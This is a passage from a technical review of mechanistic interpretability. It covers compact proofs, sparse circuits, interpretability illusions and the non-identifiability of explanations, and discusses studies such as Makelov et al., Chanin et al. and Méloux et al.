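In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues used small transformers, trained to output the largest of several numbers, to test the method that did best in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's comparison. For four numbers from 0 to 63, there are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, inputs. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. A researcher who knows that the model attends most to the largest number and copies it can reason about many inputs together. This makes the proof shorter, but the accuracy it guarantees is usually lower than the true accuracy.

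Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism. Among proofs of similar length, a more faithful account gave a better guarantee. Oversimplifying the explanation weakens the theorem but can't make it false, so the loss shows up in the result. The main obstacle was noise. A trained matrix rarely matches the simple matrix in the explanation exactly, and a proof has to allow for the small deviations combining in the worst possible way. These allowances add up from step to step, and in a large network they would probably leave no useful guarantee.

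### Training networks to be sparse

Researchers can also make the network itself simpler before explaining it. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). They trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss below a fixed target when everything outside the circuit was replaced with its average activation.

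The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with a similar training loss. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP layer produces one signal for the presence of a quotation mark and another for its type. An attention head later uses the presence signal to find the opening mark and copies the type signal to the end of the string. The researchers could follow this path through individual neurons and connections.

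At a given size, sparser models predict text less well, and Gao and colleagues estimated that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Larger models improved the trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

It is also unclear how much the sparse circuits reveal about ordinary models. A dense model may close quotation marks by the same steps, spread over many neurons, or in a different way. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. Changing an interpretable part of the sparse model could then change the dense model's behaviour in the expected direction. They called these results preliminary. Even if such changes work reliably, they may only show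 that training has produced a way to control the dense model through the sparse one.

### What each method means by "simple"

| Method | What it makes small | What it tries to preserve | What researchers set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Number of edges | The model's predictions, at each removal | Threshold, metric, corrupted prompts |
| EAP-IG | Number of edges | Performance on the task | Size of the circuit |
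| Learned masks | Number of components or edges | The model's predictions | Price of each part |
| Sparse autoencoder | Total feature activity | A layer's activations | Penalty, dictionary size |
| Description-length autoencoder | Bits per activation | A layer's activations | Acceptable error |
| Parameter decomposition | Active components and their rank | The weights and the outputs | Balance between the criteria |
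| Compact proofs | Computation needed to check a proof | A valid guarantee of accuracy | Proof strategy |
| Weight-sparse training | Non-zero weights, then circuit size | Training loss, then task loss | Sparsity, target loss |

Circuit searches count parts, so they favor what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call parsimony, while the description-length criterion favors conciseness. A sparse autoencoder's usual loss doesn't measure either one exactly, though people often treat it as a count.

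These measures can give very different results for the same circuit. Marks and colleagues' circuit for Pythia-70M is small by node count, with about 100 nodes. But those nodes come from 19 dictionaries of 32,768 features, and each feature is a direction with 512 coordinates. Writing out the dictionaries takes about 319 million numbers, while the whole model has only 70 million, so the explanation of a single behaviour is longer than the network. If researchers use the same dictionaries to explain thousands of behaviours, it is reasonable to treat them as background knowledge and count only the 100 nodes.

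## How a simple explanation can be wrong

A search that favors small results may produce an explanation with spurious simplicity, meaning it is simple because of the method, the test data or the researcher's choices rather than the network. A check that exposes this in one case often misses it in another. For example, a feature's label might fit every new text a researcher tries, even though the same method finds equally good labels in an untrained network.

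### Familiar test data

Researchers often study an attention head by replacing its keys and queries with simpler versions. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether a model simplified this way still behaves like the original on unfamiliar inputs. They trained small two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and at most 10 levels of nesting. The models had to close each bracket with one of the same type. The first layer seems to compute the nesting depth at each position, and the second seems to use that depth to find the most recent unclosed bracket.

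They simplified the second layer in three ways. The first kept only the few directions along which the keys and queries vary most. The second grouped the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each with its cluster's centre. The third made the head attend only to its highest-scoring token.

The simplified model with four directions almost always gave the same answer as the original on bracket structures that had appeared in training. On new structures, it often disagreed with the original, which was still nearly perfect. On sequences nested more deeply than any in training, the original got about 75% right. A simplified version with eight directions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original could still succeed. The simplified versions seem to keep coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even, but lose finer distinctions that matter mostly for unfamiliar sequences.

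Someone who studied these versions would underestimate the original model. They would overestimate it if they studied the version that attends only to the highest-scoring token, which matched the original everywhere except on the deeper sequences, where it did slightly better.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer models that they trained to predict the next character of Java functions. When they simplified an attention head, the model's predictions matched the original's less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for names that had already occurred in the function. Simplifying one head, apparently an induction head, reduced agreement on these names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. But they saw no gap on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because human-written code offers other clues about which bracket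 comes next. So testing on new data reveals a bad simplification only if the model's predictions on those data depend on what was removed.

These were small models, and the researchers simplified one component at a time. Simplifying a whole circuit might cause larger errors. Fitting the simplification to more varied data would probably help, but a method that keeps the directions of greatest variation will still drop an important feature that varies little. Neuroscientists have had the same trouble with the retina, where some neurons respond only to an object that moves differently from its background. Earlier experiments used bars and grids, which could not have revealed this.

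The labels researchers give to neurons also depend on the dataset they use. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the language model BERT and looked at the ten sentences in each collection that most activated a given neuron in the final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website asked what songs mean. The top sentences from one set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date. The top sentences from novels were about people taking things out of briefcases and pockets.

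Annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of neurons but for only 14% of random sets, so they weren't simply imagining patterns. However, they also found a pattern for 82% of directions chosen at random in the activation space. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

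Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the geometry of the activations. Each collection occupies its own region of the space, and BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. Testing on several collections reveals that a label is too narrow. The comparison with random directions is more damaging because it shows that a clear pattern is no evidence that the neuron is a special direction.

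Neurons that promote one particular next token may be less vulnerable to this illusion, because they should have the same effect in any context. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies such neurons. Its top-activating prompts for each neuron also came from at least two parts of a varied text collection. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations only in one kind of text.

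A circuit can also fail on the same task researchers found it for. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the sentences on which the indirect-object circuit differs most from GPT-2 small. For each of a million pairs of sentences, they ran the circuit on one sentence, gave the rest of the model activations from the other, and measured the KL divergence from the full model's predictions.

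When both sentences had the same place and object, as in the original experiments, the average divergence was 0.59 but the largest was 8.83. If the full model gave its answer a probability of 1, a divergence of 8.83 would mean that the circuit gave that answer a probability of about 1 in 7,000. The sentences involved are quite ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives a necklace to someone. The full model favors "Stephen", while the circuit gives "Jacob" a logit more than 6 higher than any other word's.

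When the replacement sentence could have a different place and object, the average divergence rose to 5.15 and the largest to 14.64. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso consider this a fair test, because Wang and colleagues' account of the circuit doesn't mention places or objects. In the necklace sentence, the circuit predicted the wrong name. That is a failure even if a circuit for choosing between two names needn't reproduce the probability of "them", which affects the divergence because the divergence covers every word in the vocabulary.

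Seven of ten sentences on which the circuit did especially badly in the first test involve a kiss or a necklace, so components outside the circuit may become active in romantic contexts. This is only a guess, because the test sentences used just eight objects and two of these ten involve a basketball. A circuit for another task did much better, which shows that the test can be passed. In that task GPT-2 small completes phrases such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The largest divergence was 0.60, and even in the ten worst cases the circuit's most likely answers were valid years.

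The two researchers also calculated how many inputs such a test needs. Suppose someone measures the divergence on 1,049 random inputs and takes the 99.5th percentile of the results. With 95% confidence, this value is at least as high as the true 99th percentile. About a thousand inputs are enough to put an upper bound, at that confidence level, on the circuit's divergence for all but the worst 1% of cases. Learning about that last 1% requires many more inputs or a deliberate search for failures.

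### A dormant pathway

Interventions can create spurious simplicity too. Instead of patching a whole component, researchers can patch one direction in its activation space. If $v$ is a direction of length 1 and $h_A$ and $h_B$ are a component's activations on two inputs, patching from A into B gives

$$h_B+(v\cdot h_A-v\cdot h_B)\,v$$

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction for which this patch changes the output as the researcher wants. If it succeeds, the resulting explanation is very simple: the model stores a variable in a single direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can succeed even if the model doesn't use that direction.

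Their example is a network that returns its input $x$. It has three hidden units with values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is

$$y=0\cdot h_1+2\cdot h_2+1\cdot h_3$$

The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second unit is dormant, which means that it could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries the input to the output. Now patch from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, which mixes the first two units:

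1. The activations are $(5,0,5)$ and $(1,0,1)$, and their projections on the direction are $5/\sqrt{2}$ and $1/\sqrt{2}$.
2. The difference is $4/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds $(2,2,0)$ to $(1,0,1)$.
3. The patched activation is $(3,2,1)$, and the output is $0\cdot 3+2\cdot 2+1\cdot 1=5$.

The output is exactly what patching the third unit would have produced, but this patch leaves the third unit unchanged. It picks up the difference between the inputs from the first unit and changes the output through the second, which does nothing in a normal run.

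Makelov and colleagues tested whether this happens in GPT-2 small, using the indirect-object task. In this task, the S-Inhibition Heads send the Name Mover Heads a signal about whether the repeated name comes first or second. They ran DAS in an MLP layer that lies between these two groups of heads but seems to contribute little to the task. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions of the layer's activations have no effect on its output, so DAS has many disconnected directions to exploit. They also ran DAS in the residual stream, which the signal has to pass through. In this table, a 100% reduction means that the two names are on average equally likely after the patch.

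| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

For the residual stream, the disconnected part is the part that doesn't affect the queries of the Name Mover Heads. Removing it changes the effect little, but removing the disconnected part in the MLP layer eliminates most of the effect. The researchers also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. This is probably their best evidence, because a direction that works with random weights can't show what the layer learned.

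The same mechanism may explain why other researchers could change a fact in a model by editing a layer that didn't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues showed that, in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, such an edit is approximately equivalent to an intervention on one direction, and that the intervention's effect depends on the direction's disconnected part. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway, so its success doesn't show where the model stored the fact.

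Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, disagree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that these directions are real features of how the network represents information, and that the test for illusions rejects good explanations. In the toy network, the third unit's direction, $(0,0,1)$, can be split into a disconnected part, $(0,-0.4,0.8)$, and a remainder, $(0,0.4,0.2)$. They calculate that patching from 5 into 1 along the remainder alone gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the one direction that carries the signal.

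That result depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1 makes the problem disappear. Patching along the rescaled remainder gives the activation $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and an output of $2\cdot 1.6+1.8=5$. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code does this rescaling, but they say it makes the problem worse.

But the rescaled test also gives 5 for the illusory direction. The toy network's output depends on only one combination of the units, so removing the disconnected part of either direction leaves that combination. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works. In GPT-2 small, the connected part of the MLP's activations has hundreds of dimensions, and the test did distinguish the direction in the MLP from the one in the residual stream.

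The two groups also disagree about whether DAS found anything in the MLP layer. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, patching a direction in the residual stream produced the expected answer 70% of the time, compared with 4% for a direction in the MLP layer. They regard the 4% result as a failure to find structure rather than an illusion of it. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components contribute to this signal, so a direction that removes almost half the logit difference matters even if it rarely flips the answer by itself.

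Wu and colleagues object that a percentage reduction in logit difference can mislead. An intervention that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference but changes nothing of interest. The objection is a good reason to report both measures, but it doesn't apply to the experiment, where the average logit difference started at about 3.5.

Their criticism of another experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction for each pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. Such a direction might just insert the other prompt's answer, and it probably wouldn't work for any other fact. The indirect-object experiment doesn't have this weakness, because Makelov and colleagues tested those directions on new names, objects and sentence templates.

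Another possible explanation of the MLP results is that the layer contains two directions that both carry the position of the repeated name and normally cancel out, so that patching one upsets the balance. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely, partly because of the random weights and partly because strong features that cancel almost exactly seem improbable. The second reason is a preference for simplicity, used as a razor of denial.

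They also admit that their account treats MLP layers and attention heads as natural units. In the toy network, rotating the axes can make the illusory direction the one that carries the signal. But a researcher can notice that something is wrong without settling whether these units are natural, because patching the whole layer had no useful effect.

### What a sparsity penalty rewards

The penalty on total feature activity in sparse autoencoders can produce features that look simpler than what the network represents. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) analyses pairs of features in which one implies the other.

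Suppose a network represents "begins with S" as a direction $a$ and "is the word *sugar*" as a perpendicular direction $b$, both of length 1. The word "sand" produces the activation $a$, and "sugar" produces $a+b$. The obvious dictionary has one feature for each direction. On "sugar" both features have the value 1, so the total activity is 2.

Now tilt the "sugar" feature towards $a$, so that it points along $b+\delta a$, rescaled to length 1. To reconstruct "sugar" exactly, this feature needs the value $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, and the "begins with S" feature needs only $1-\delta$. The total activity is

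$$1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

which falls from 2 at $\delta=0$ to 1.41 at $\delta=1$. At that point, the "begins with S" feature is silent on "sugar", because the "sugar" feature has absorbed its role. The reconstruction is perfect at every stage, so only the penalty decides between these dictionaries, and it favors the one with complete absorption. Chanin and colleagues prove that reconstruction stays perfect and the penalty falls in this way for a general family of such features.

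A researcher who looked at the words that most activate the "begins with S" feature would find only words beginning with S and would label it accordingly. The label would be nearly right, but the feature would fail to activate on some words that the network itself still represents as beginning with S. Reconstruction error wouldn't reveal these exceptions, because the autoencoder reconstructs everything. Finding them requires checking an independent list of words that begin with S for any that don't activate the feature. This is easy for first letters, but no such list exists for many of the concepts that researchers most want to find, such as deception.

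A related problem is feature splitting, where one broad feature in a small dictionary may become several narrow ones in a larger dictionary. Some researchers hoped that a suitable dictionary would still contain a canonical set of features, meaning a unique and complete list of units that can't be divided further. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) presents two kinds of evidence against this.

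The first experiment inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some could replace similar features already there. Others improved the smaller dictionary's performance, which means it had been missing some information. The second experiment trained an autoencoder on the feature directions of another autoencoder. Many of those features could be split into features like the ones in a smaller dictionary. For example, a feature for Paris might combine one for France with one for cities.

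The second result is a little weaker than the first, because the second autoencoder also favors sparsity and may split features partly for that reason. Still, a claim such as "the model has a single feature for Paris" seems to depend on the dictionary, and a dictionary of a different size could give a different count. Leask and colleagues suggest that researchers either look for other ways to find basic units or choose a dictionary size that suits the task.

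Inserting features from a larger dictionary is one way to measure what an explanation leaves out. A more direct way, used by Marks and colleagues, is to delete the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct and measure how much performance drops. A short list of features is a much weaker explanation if the network can't do the task without the deleted part.

### Interpretable features in untrained networks

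A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any explanation of what it has learned must be wrong. Researchers can therefore run an interpretability method on such a network to see how much of the method's apparent success is unrelated to training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this with sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) and found that the autoencoders produce interpretable features even from randomly initialised transformers.

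Automated scores of this kind typically come from a language model, which reads text on which a feature is active, writes a description of the feature, and uses that description to predict where the feature will be active in other text. More accurate predictions give a higher score. These scores don't separate trained networks from random ones, so a high score can't show that a feature reflects something the network learned.

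Text has plenty of structure before any network processes it, and even a transformer with random weights starts from the same vector every time a given word occurs. An autoencoder trained on its activations could easily find a feature that is active on the word "Tuesday". The description "the word *Tuesday*" would be accurate and would predict the feature's activity very well, but it would be a mistake to infer that the network had learned a concept of Tuesday.

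The result is evidence against the scores more than against the features. Features from a trained network could be more abstract than those from a random network, or affect the output in ways those don't, without scoring better. To show that a feature matters, researchers need a measure on which trained networks do clearly better. An obvious candidate is how the output changes when they intervene on the feature.

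*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares findings like these with false positives in brain imaging. Its title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Their analysis found apparently active spots in its brain, which disappeared when they corrected for the number of tests. If a researcher tests 50,000 small volumes of a brain with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, about 50 will seem to respond by chance. At the same rate, about 33 features in a dictionary of 32,768 would pass a test for any behaviour by chance.

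The comparison applies to only one of two problems. A stricter threshold or fresh data would remove most of the 33 accidental features. But the explanation "Tuesday" would pass the test on fresh data every time, because the feature really is active on that word in the random network. Only a control network, not statistical correction, can help with this second problem.

The appropriate control depends on the claim. For a claim that a neuron is a meaningful unit, the right comparison is with random directions in the same trained network, as in the BERT study. To test whether a particular layer stores a variable, one can randomise only that layer, as Makelov and colleagues did. A fully random network suits claims about what training produced, and Conmy and colleagues used scrambled networks this way to test circuit searches.

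### Behaviours with neat circuits

None of these checks corrects for the choice of which behaviours to study. Activation patching works best when two prompts differ in one respect and each has a one-word answer, so it suits completing a sentence with a name or a year better than writing a persuasive paragraph. Researchers also prefer behaviours they expect to understand. Both the method and this preference favour behaviours with small, tidy circuits.

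Suppose 10 out of 100 behaviours have a small circuit, and researchers are fairly good at guessing which ones. They study 8 of those 10 and 4 of the other 90, but abandon the 4 when no clear circuit emerges. Every published circuit would then be small, even though 90 of the 100 behaviours have no small circuit. These numbers are hypothetical. The real ones are unknown because researchers rarely report the behaviours they abandon.

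Researchers can also select cases within a task. Friedman and colleagues restricted their comparison on computer code to cases that the model got right, as Nikankin and colleagues did when they scored their arithmetic circuit. This is reasonable for studying how a model succeeds, but it makes the mechanism look more reliable than it is. GPT-2 small is rarely wrong on the indirect-object task, so a circuit that always preferred the right name would agree with it on about 99% of sentences without explaining any of the model's errors.

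*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines whether circuits explain a model's errors. Its case study of the indirect-object task compares the circuit's choice between the two names with the model's choice on each prompt. It also considers 3,574 possible additions to the circuit, each an attention head at a particular kind of position. Counting agreement separately for the prompts the model gets wrong is a simple way to catch a circuit that describes the task better than it describes the model.

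In Friedman and colleagues' experiments on code, the simplified attention heads did worst in languages other than Java on the predictions that most resemble an algorithm, such as closing a bracket or repeating an earlier name. They did better on spaces and keywords, which the model can often predict from nearby text. So a slightly oversimplified description may fail most clearly on new inputs when the behaviour is one of the easiest to describe in a few steps.

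The most direct remedy would be to choose behaviours before knowing whether a small circuit can explain them. For example, a researcher could draw predictions at random from ordinary text, run the same circuit search on each, and report how often it finds no small, faithful circuit. Choosing easy tasks doesn't make any one explanation false. But if researchers expect the next circuit to be small because earlier ones were, they are generalising from behaviours they picked partly because they expected small circuits.

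## When several explanations fit the same network

Rival explanations of the same network can pass all of these checks. Statisticians call a model non-identifiable when different parameter values predict exactly the same data. For example, if an outcome always equals $(a+b)x$, no amount of data on $x$ and the outcome is enough to determine $a$ and $b$ separately. Similarly, explanations of a network are non-identifiable when several incompatible ones satisfy every criterion that researchers apply.

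Simplicity may not decide between explanations that fit the same network equally well, though it seems a natural criterion. The explanations may be equally simple, and when they aren't, their ranking may depend on how simplicity is measured.

### Interchange interventions

To count rival explanations, researchers need a test of whether a network implements a given algorithm. Comparing outputs is too weak, because many algorithms produce the same outputs. The theory of causal abstraction gives a stricter test, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a common language for mechanistic interpretability. The test requires that interventions on the network have the same effects as the matching interventions on the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write this as

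$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i))=\text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $L_i$ is the network under intervention $i$, and $H_{\omega(i)}$ is the algorithm under the matching intervention. The map $\tau$ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables.

A simplified version of their example shows how this works. A network receives four bits and should answer yes if the pairs $(x_1,x_2)$ and $(x_3,x_4)$ both match or both fail to match. The proposed algorithm first works out $B_1$, whether the first pair matches, and $B_2$, whether the second does. It answers yes if $B_1=B_2$. The network has four hidden units,

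$$h_1=\max(0,x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\max(0,x_2-x_1),\quad h_3=\max(0,x_3-x_4),\quad h_4=\max(0,x_4-x_3)$$

and its output is $y=|h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4|$, where 0 means yes. The hypothesis is that $h_1$ and $h_2$ together hold $B_1$, and that equal values mean a match. An interchange intervention tests it like this:

1. Run the base input, 1100. Both pairs match, so the answer is yes, and all four hidden units are 0.
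2. Run the source input, 1001. Neither pair matches, so the answer is yes again. The hidden units are 1, 0, 0, 1.
3. Rerun the algorithm on the base input with $B_1$ from the source. Now only the second pair counts as matching, so the algorithm answers no.
4. Rerun the network on the base input with $h_1$ and $h_2$ from the source. The hidden units are 1, 0, 0, 0, so $y=1$ and the network answers no.

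The algorithm and the network agree, although the network answers yes to each input on its own. This is activation patching in which the algorithm predicts the result. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs on which the algorithm correctly predicts the network's answer. The 16 inputs give 256 pairs, and this hypothesis is right about all of them. The hypothesis that $h_1$ alone holds $B_1$ would be right about only 168, or 66%.

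### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. They tested both of the usual research strategies, which are to find a circuit and then interpret its parts, or to start with an algorithm and look for a place in the network where it might run.

The main example from Méloux and colleagues is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. It computes XOR, so it returns 1 when exactly one input is 1. For the circuit-first strategy, they ran every possible circuit as a separate network, with everything else deleted, and called it perfect if it got every answer right. They then tried to read each neuron in a perfect circuit as a logic gate by choosing a boundary between activations that count as 0 and those that count as 1. Each reading had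 to be consistent with the readings of the neurons feeding into it.

For the algorithm-first strategy, the researchers assigned the intermediate steps of a candidate algorithm to groups of neurons and kept the assignments with an interchange intervention accuracy of 1. The table gives the counts for this network and another of the same size that they also trained on XOR.

| | Main example | Second example |
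|---|---|---|
| Perfect circuits | 85 | 59 |
| Interpretations of those circuits | 45,543 | 114,230 |
| Average per circuit | 536 | 1,936 |
| Algorithms tested | 2 | 56 |
| Algorithms that aligned perfectly | 2 | 4 |
| Perfect placements | 159 | 12 |

Larger networks had many more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the search covered only the sparser circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

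Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decrease levelled off after four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs roughly halved the number of perfect circuits but more than doubled the total number of interpretations. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

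One perfect circuit in the second XOR network has 24 interpretations, and the first neuron in its first hidden layer shows where some of them come from. The neuron can be interpreted as NAND (no only if both inputs are yes) if the boundary is at −0.003, or as NOR (yes only if neither input is) if the boundary is at 0.321. Its activation is evidently high when neither input is yes, lower when one is, and lowest when both are. An interpretation with only two values has to group the middle case with one of the others, and either grouping can fit into a consistent interpretation of the whole circuit.

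The counts overstate how many really different explanations there are. Two of the four algorithms that aligned with the second network are

$$\neg(A\wedge B)\wedge(A\vee B)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\neg\big((A\wedge B)\vee\neg(A\vee B)\big)$$

Some of the algorithms use the same neurons and differ only in which activations count as 1, so it is hard to see them as rival explanations. The other two compute XOR and then combine it with $A\vee B$ again, which doesn't change the result. A preference for simplicity would rightly eliminate those two.

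But simplicity can't settle every remaining choice. Either the first or the third neuron of the first hidden layer can supply $A\vee B$, and both placements have the same number of neurons and the same formula. The ranking of the two formulas also depends on the vocabulary. With AND, OR and NOT, the first formula takes four operations and the second takes five. If NAND and NOR also count as single operations, each formula takes three. Méloux and colleagues add that even where one explanation is simpler, it would be odd to reject an entirely different one only for having one more node.

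These are toy networks, and XOR has only four distinct inputs apart from noise. A circuit in a language model has to match the model on far more cases, which should rule out many competing explanations. However, a language model has vastly more candidate circuits, and in these experiments larger networks had more explanations. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models needs to show why.

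### Alignment maps that do the computing

The interchange test also depends on how researchers may translate activations into variables. Geiger and colleagues describe another circuit for the task with two pairs of bits. One of its variables, $D_1$, records whether the first pair matches, and another, $D_2$, holds the final answer, which the circuit computes from all four bits in a single step. The circuit never seems to compute whether the second pair matches. But that pair matches exactly when $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal, so someone can define $B_2$ as whether they are equal, and the circuit then counts as running the two-step algorithm. The translation thus performs part of the computation it is supposed to reveal. Under this translation, changing $B_1$ while keeping $B_2$ fixed means changing both $D_1$ and $D_2$.

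Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this can go as far as one likes. If the translation, or alignment map, can be any invertible function of a layer's activations, then any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it. The theorem has some further conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all texts is.
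- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

Roughly, the first three conditions allow the map to work like a lookup table. It can identify the input from the activations and assign the value the algorithm's variable should have. After a swap, it can output an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

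They then checked whether such maps can be learned in practice. In one task, a network compared two pairs made of four-number lists instead of bits. When they allowed only rotations of the activations, as in DAS, accuracy fell in the third layer of a trained network. The drop disappeared when they used an invertible neural network as the map. From the rotation results alone, a researcher might conclude that the earlier layers hold the result of each comparison in a more accessible form. With the most complex maps, accuracy exceeded 80% even on a network with random weights.

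For the indirect-object task, Sutter and colleagues proposed an algorithm with one variable, which records the order of the names. Using a powerful map, they aligned it almost perfectly with untrained Pythia models of every size they tried, from 31 to 410 million parameters, and somewhat less accurately with two trained models that had never learned the task. A model that can't do the task isn't using an algorithm that solves it, so the map must have supplied most of the solution.

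There are good reasons to restrict the maps. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance, whereas an eight-layer neural map was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument for linear maps. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may learn part of the task too.

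A researcher can also require a map to work on new cases. The neural map had low accuracy on test sentences when their names differed from those in the training sentences. This test is useful because a map that has only memorised names will fail it. Geiger and colleagues likewise think that the question of which maps to admit is best studied together with generalisation and prediction. Even on familiar data, the neural map reached only about 50% accuracy for an algorithm that copies the first list of numbers. Sutter and colleagues blame the map's limited capacity. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists but doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it.

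But a researcher who allows only linear maps could miss concepts that networks encode non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that such concepts exist. Linear maps can also be misleading. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some can connect causally unrelated features so that they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one test, the gender of a sentence's subject came to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone were too limited to recover meaningful representations in some tasks, but more expressive linear maps increased the risk of such spurious pathways.

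So simplicity matters for the map as well as for the algorithm. A two-step algorithm is not a short explanation if the map is an eight-layer neural network. Researchers could add the two lengths together, but they would still have to decide how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy is worth. Sutter and colleagues point out that the same question arose about probes, and that researchers proposed several measures without settling it.

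### Two accounts of group multiplication

Non-identifiability can also lead to disagreements about real trained networks. One disagreement is about networks that learn to multiply the elements of a group, a set with an operation that combines any two elements into a third. For example, the 120 rearrangements of five objects form a group, and multiplying two of them means doing one after the other.

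*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposes that networks trained on group multiplication turn each element into a matrix, multiply the matrices, and give the highest score to the element whose matrix matches the product. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studies networks trained on rearrangements of five and six objects and describes a different algorithm, in which neurons track which coset an element belongs to. A coset is a block of elements that share a certain property.

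The two accounts are easy to confuse because their mathematics overlaps. Suppose one rearrangement moves the object in position 1 to position 3, and the next moves the object in position 3 to position 5. Together they move it from 1 to 5, which narrows the answer from 120 possible rearrangements to 24. All the rearrangements that move 1 to 3 form a coset. We can also write each rearrangement as a five-by-five matrix of zeros and ones, where a single entry records whether 1 moves to 3. A neuron that responds to this coset therefore also responds to that matrix entry. Such neurons support both accounts, so researchers have to look at how the network combines the neurons to tell the accounts apart.

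Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried to settle the question in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*. They found structure that neither account had described and proposed a more complete explanation that partly unifies the two. They then turned it into a compact proof of the network's accuracy. For rearrangements of five objects, the proof took about a third as long as checking all 14,400 pairs, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. Neither earlier explanation alone gave them a useful guarantee.

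A proof of a network's accuracy that is built from an explanation is better evidence for that explanation than a correlation between neurons and cosets or matrices, because a proof has to account for every step. But more than half of the networks didn't get such a guarantee, and failure to build a proof from a rival explanation may partly reflect how hard someone tried. A proof also doesn't show that the explanation behind it is unique, since another explanation might give an equally good proof.

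### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Circuits from larger models can look like competing explanations when they are not. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether a language model uses different mechanisms for common and rare words. The model reads five words, a target word, ten distracting words, and the same five words again, and should then predict the target. The same rule applies whatever the words are.

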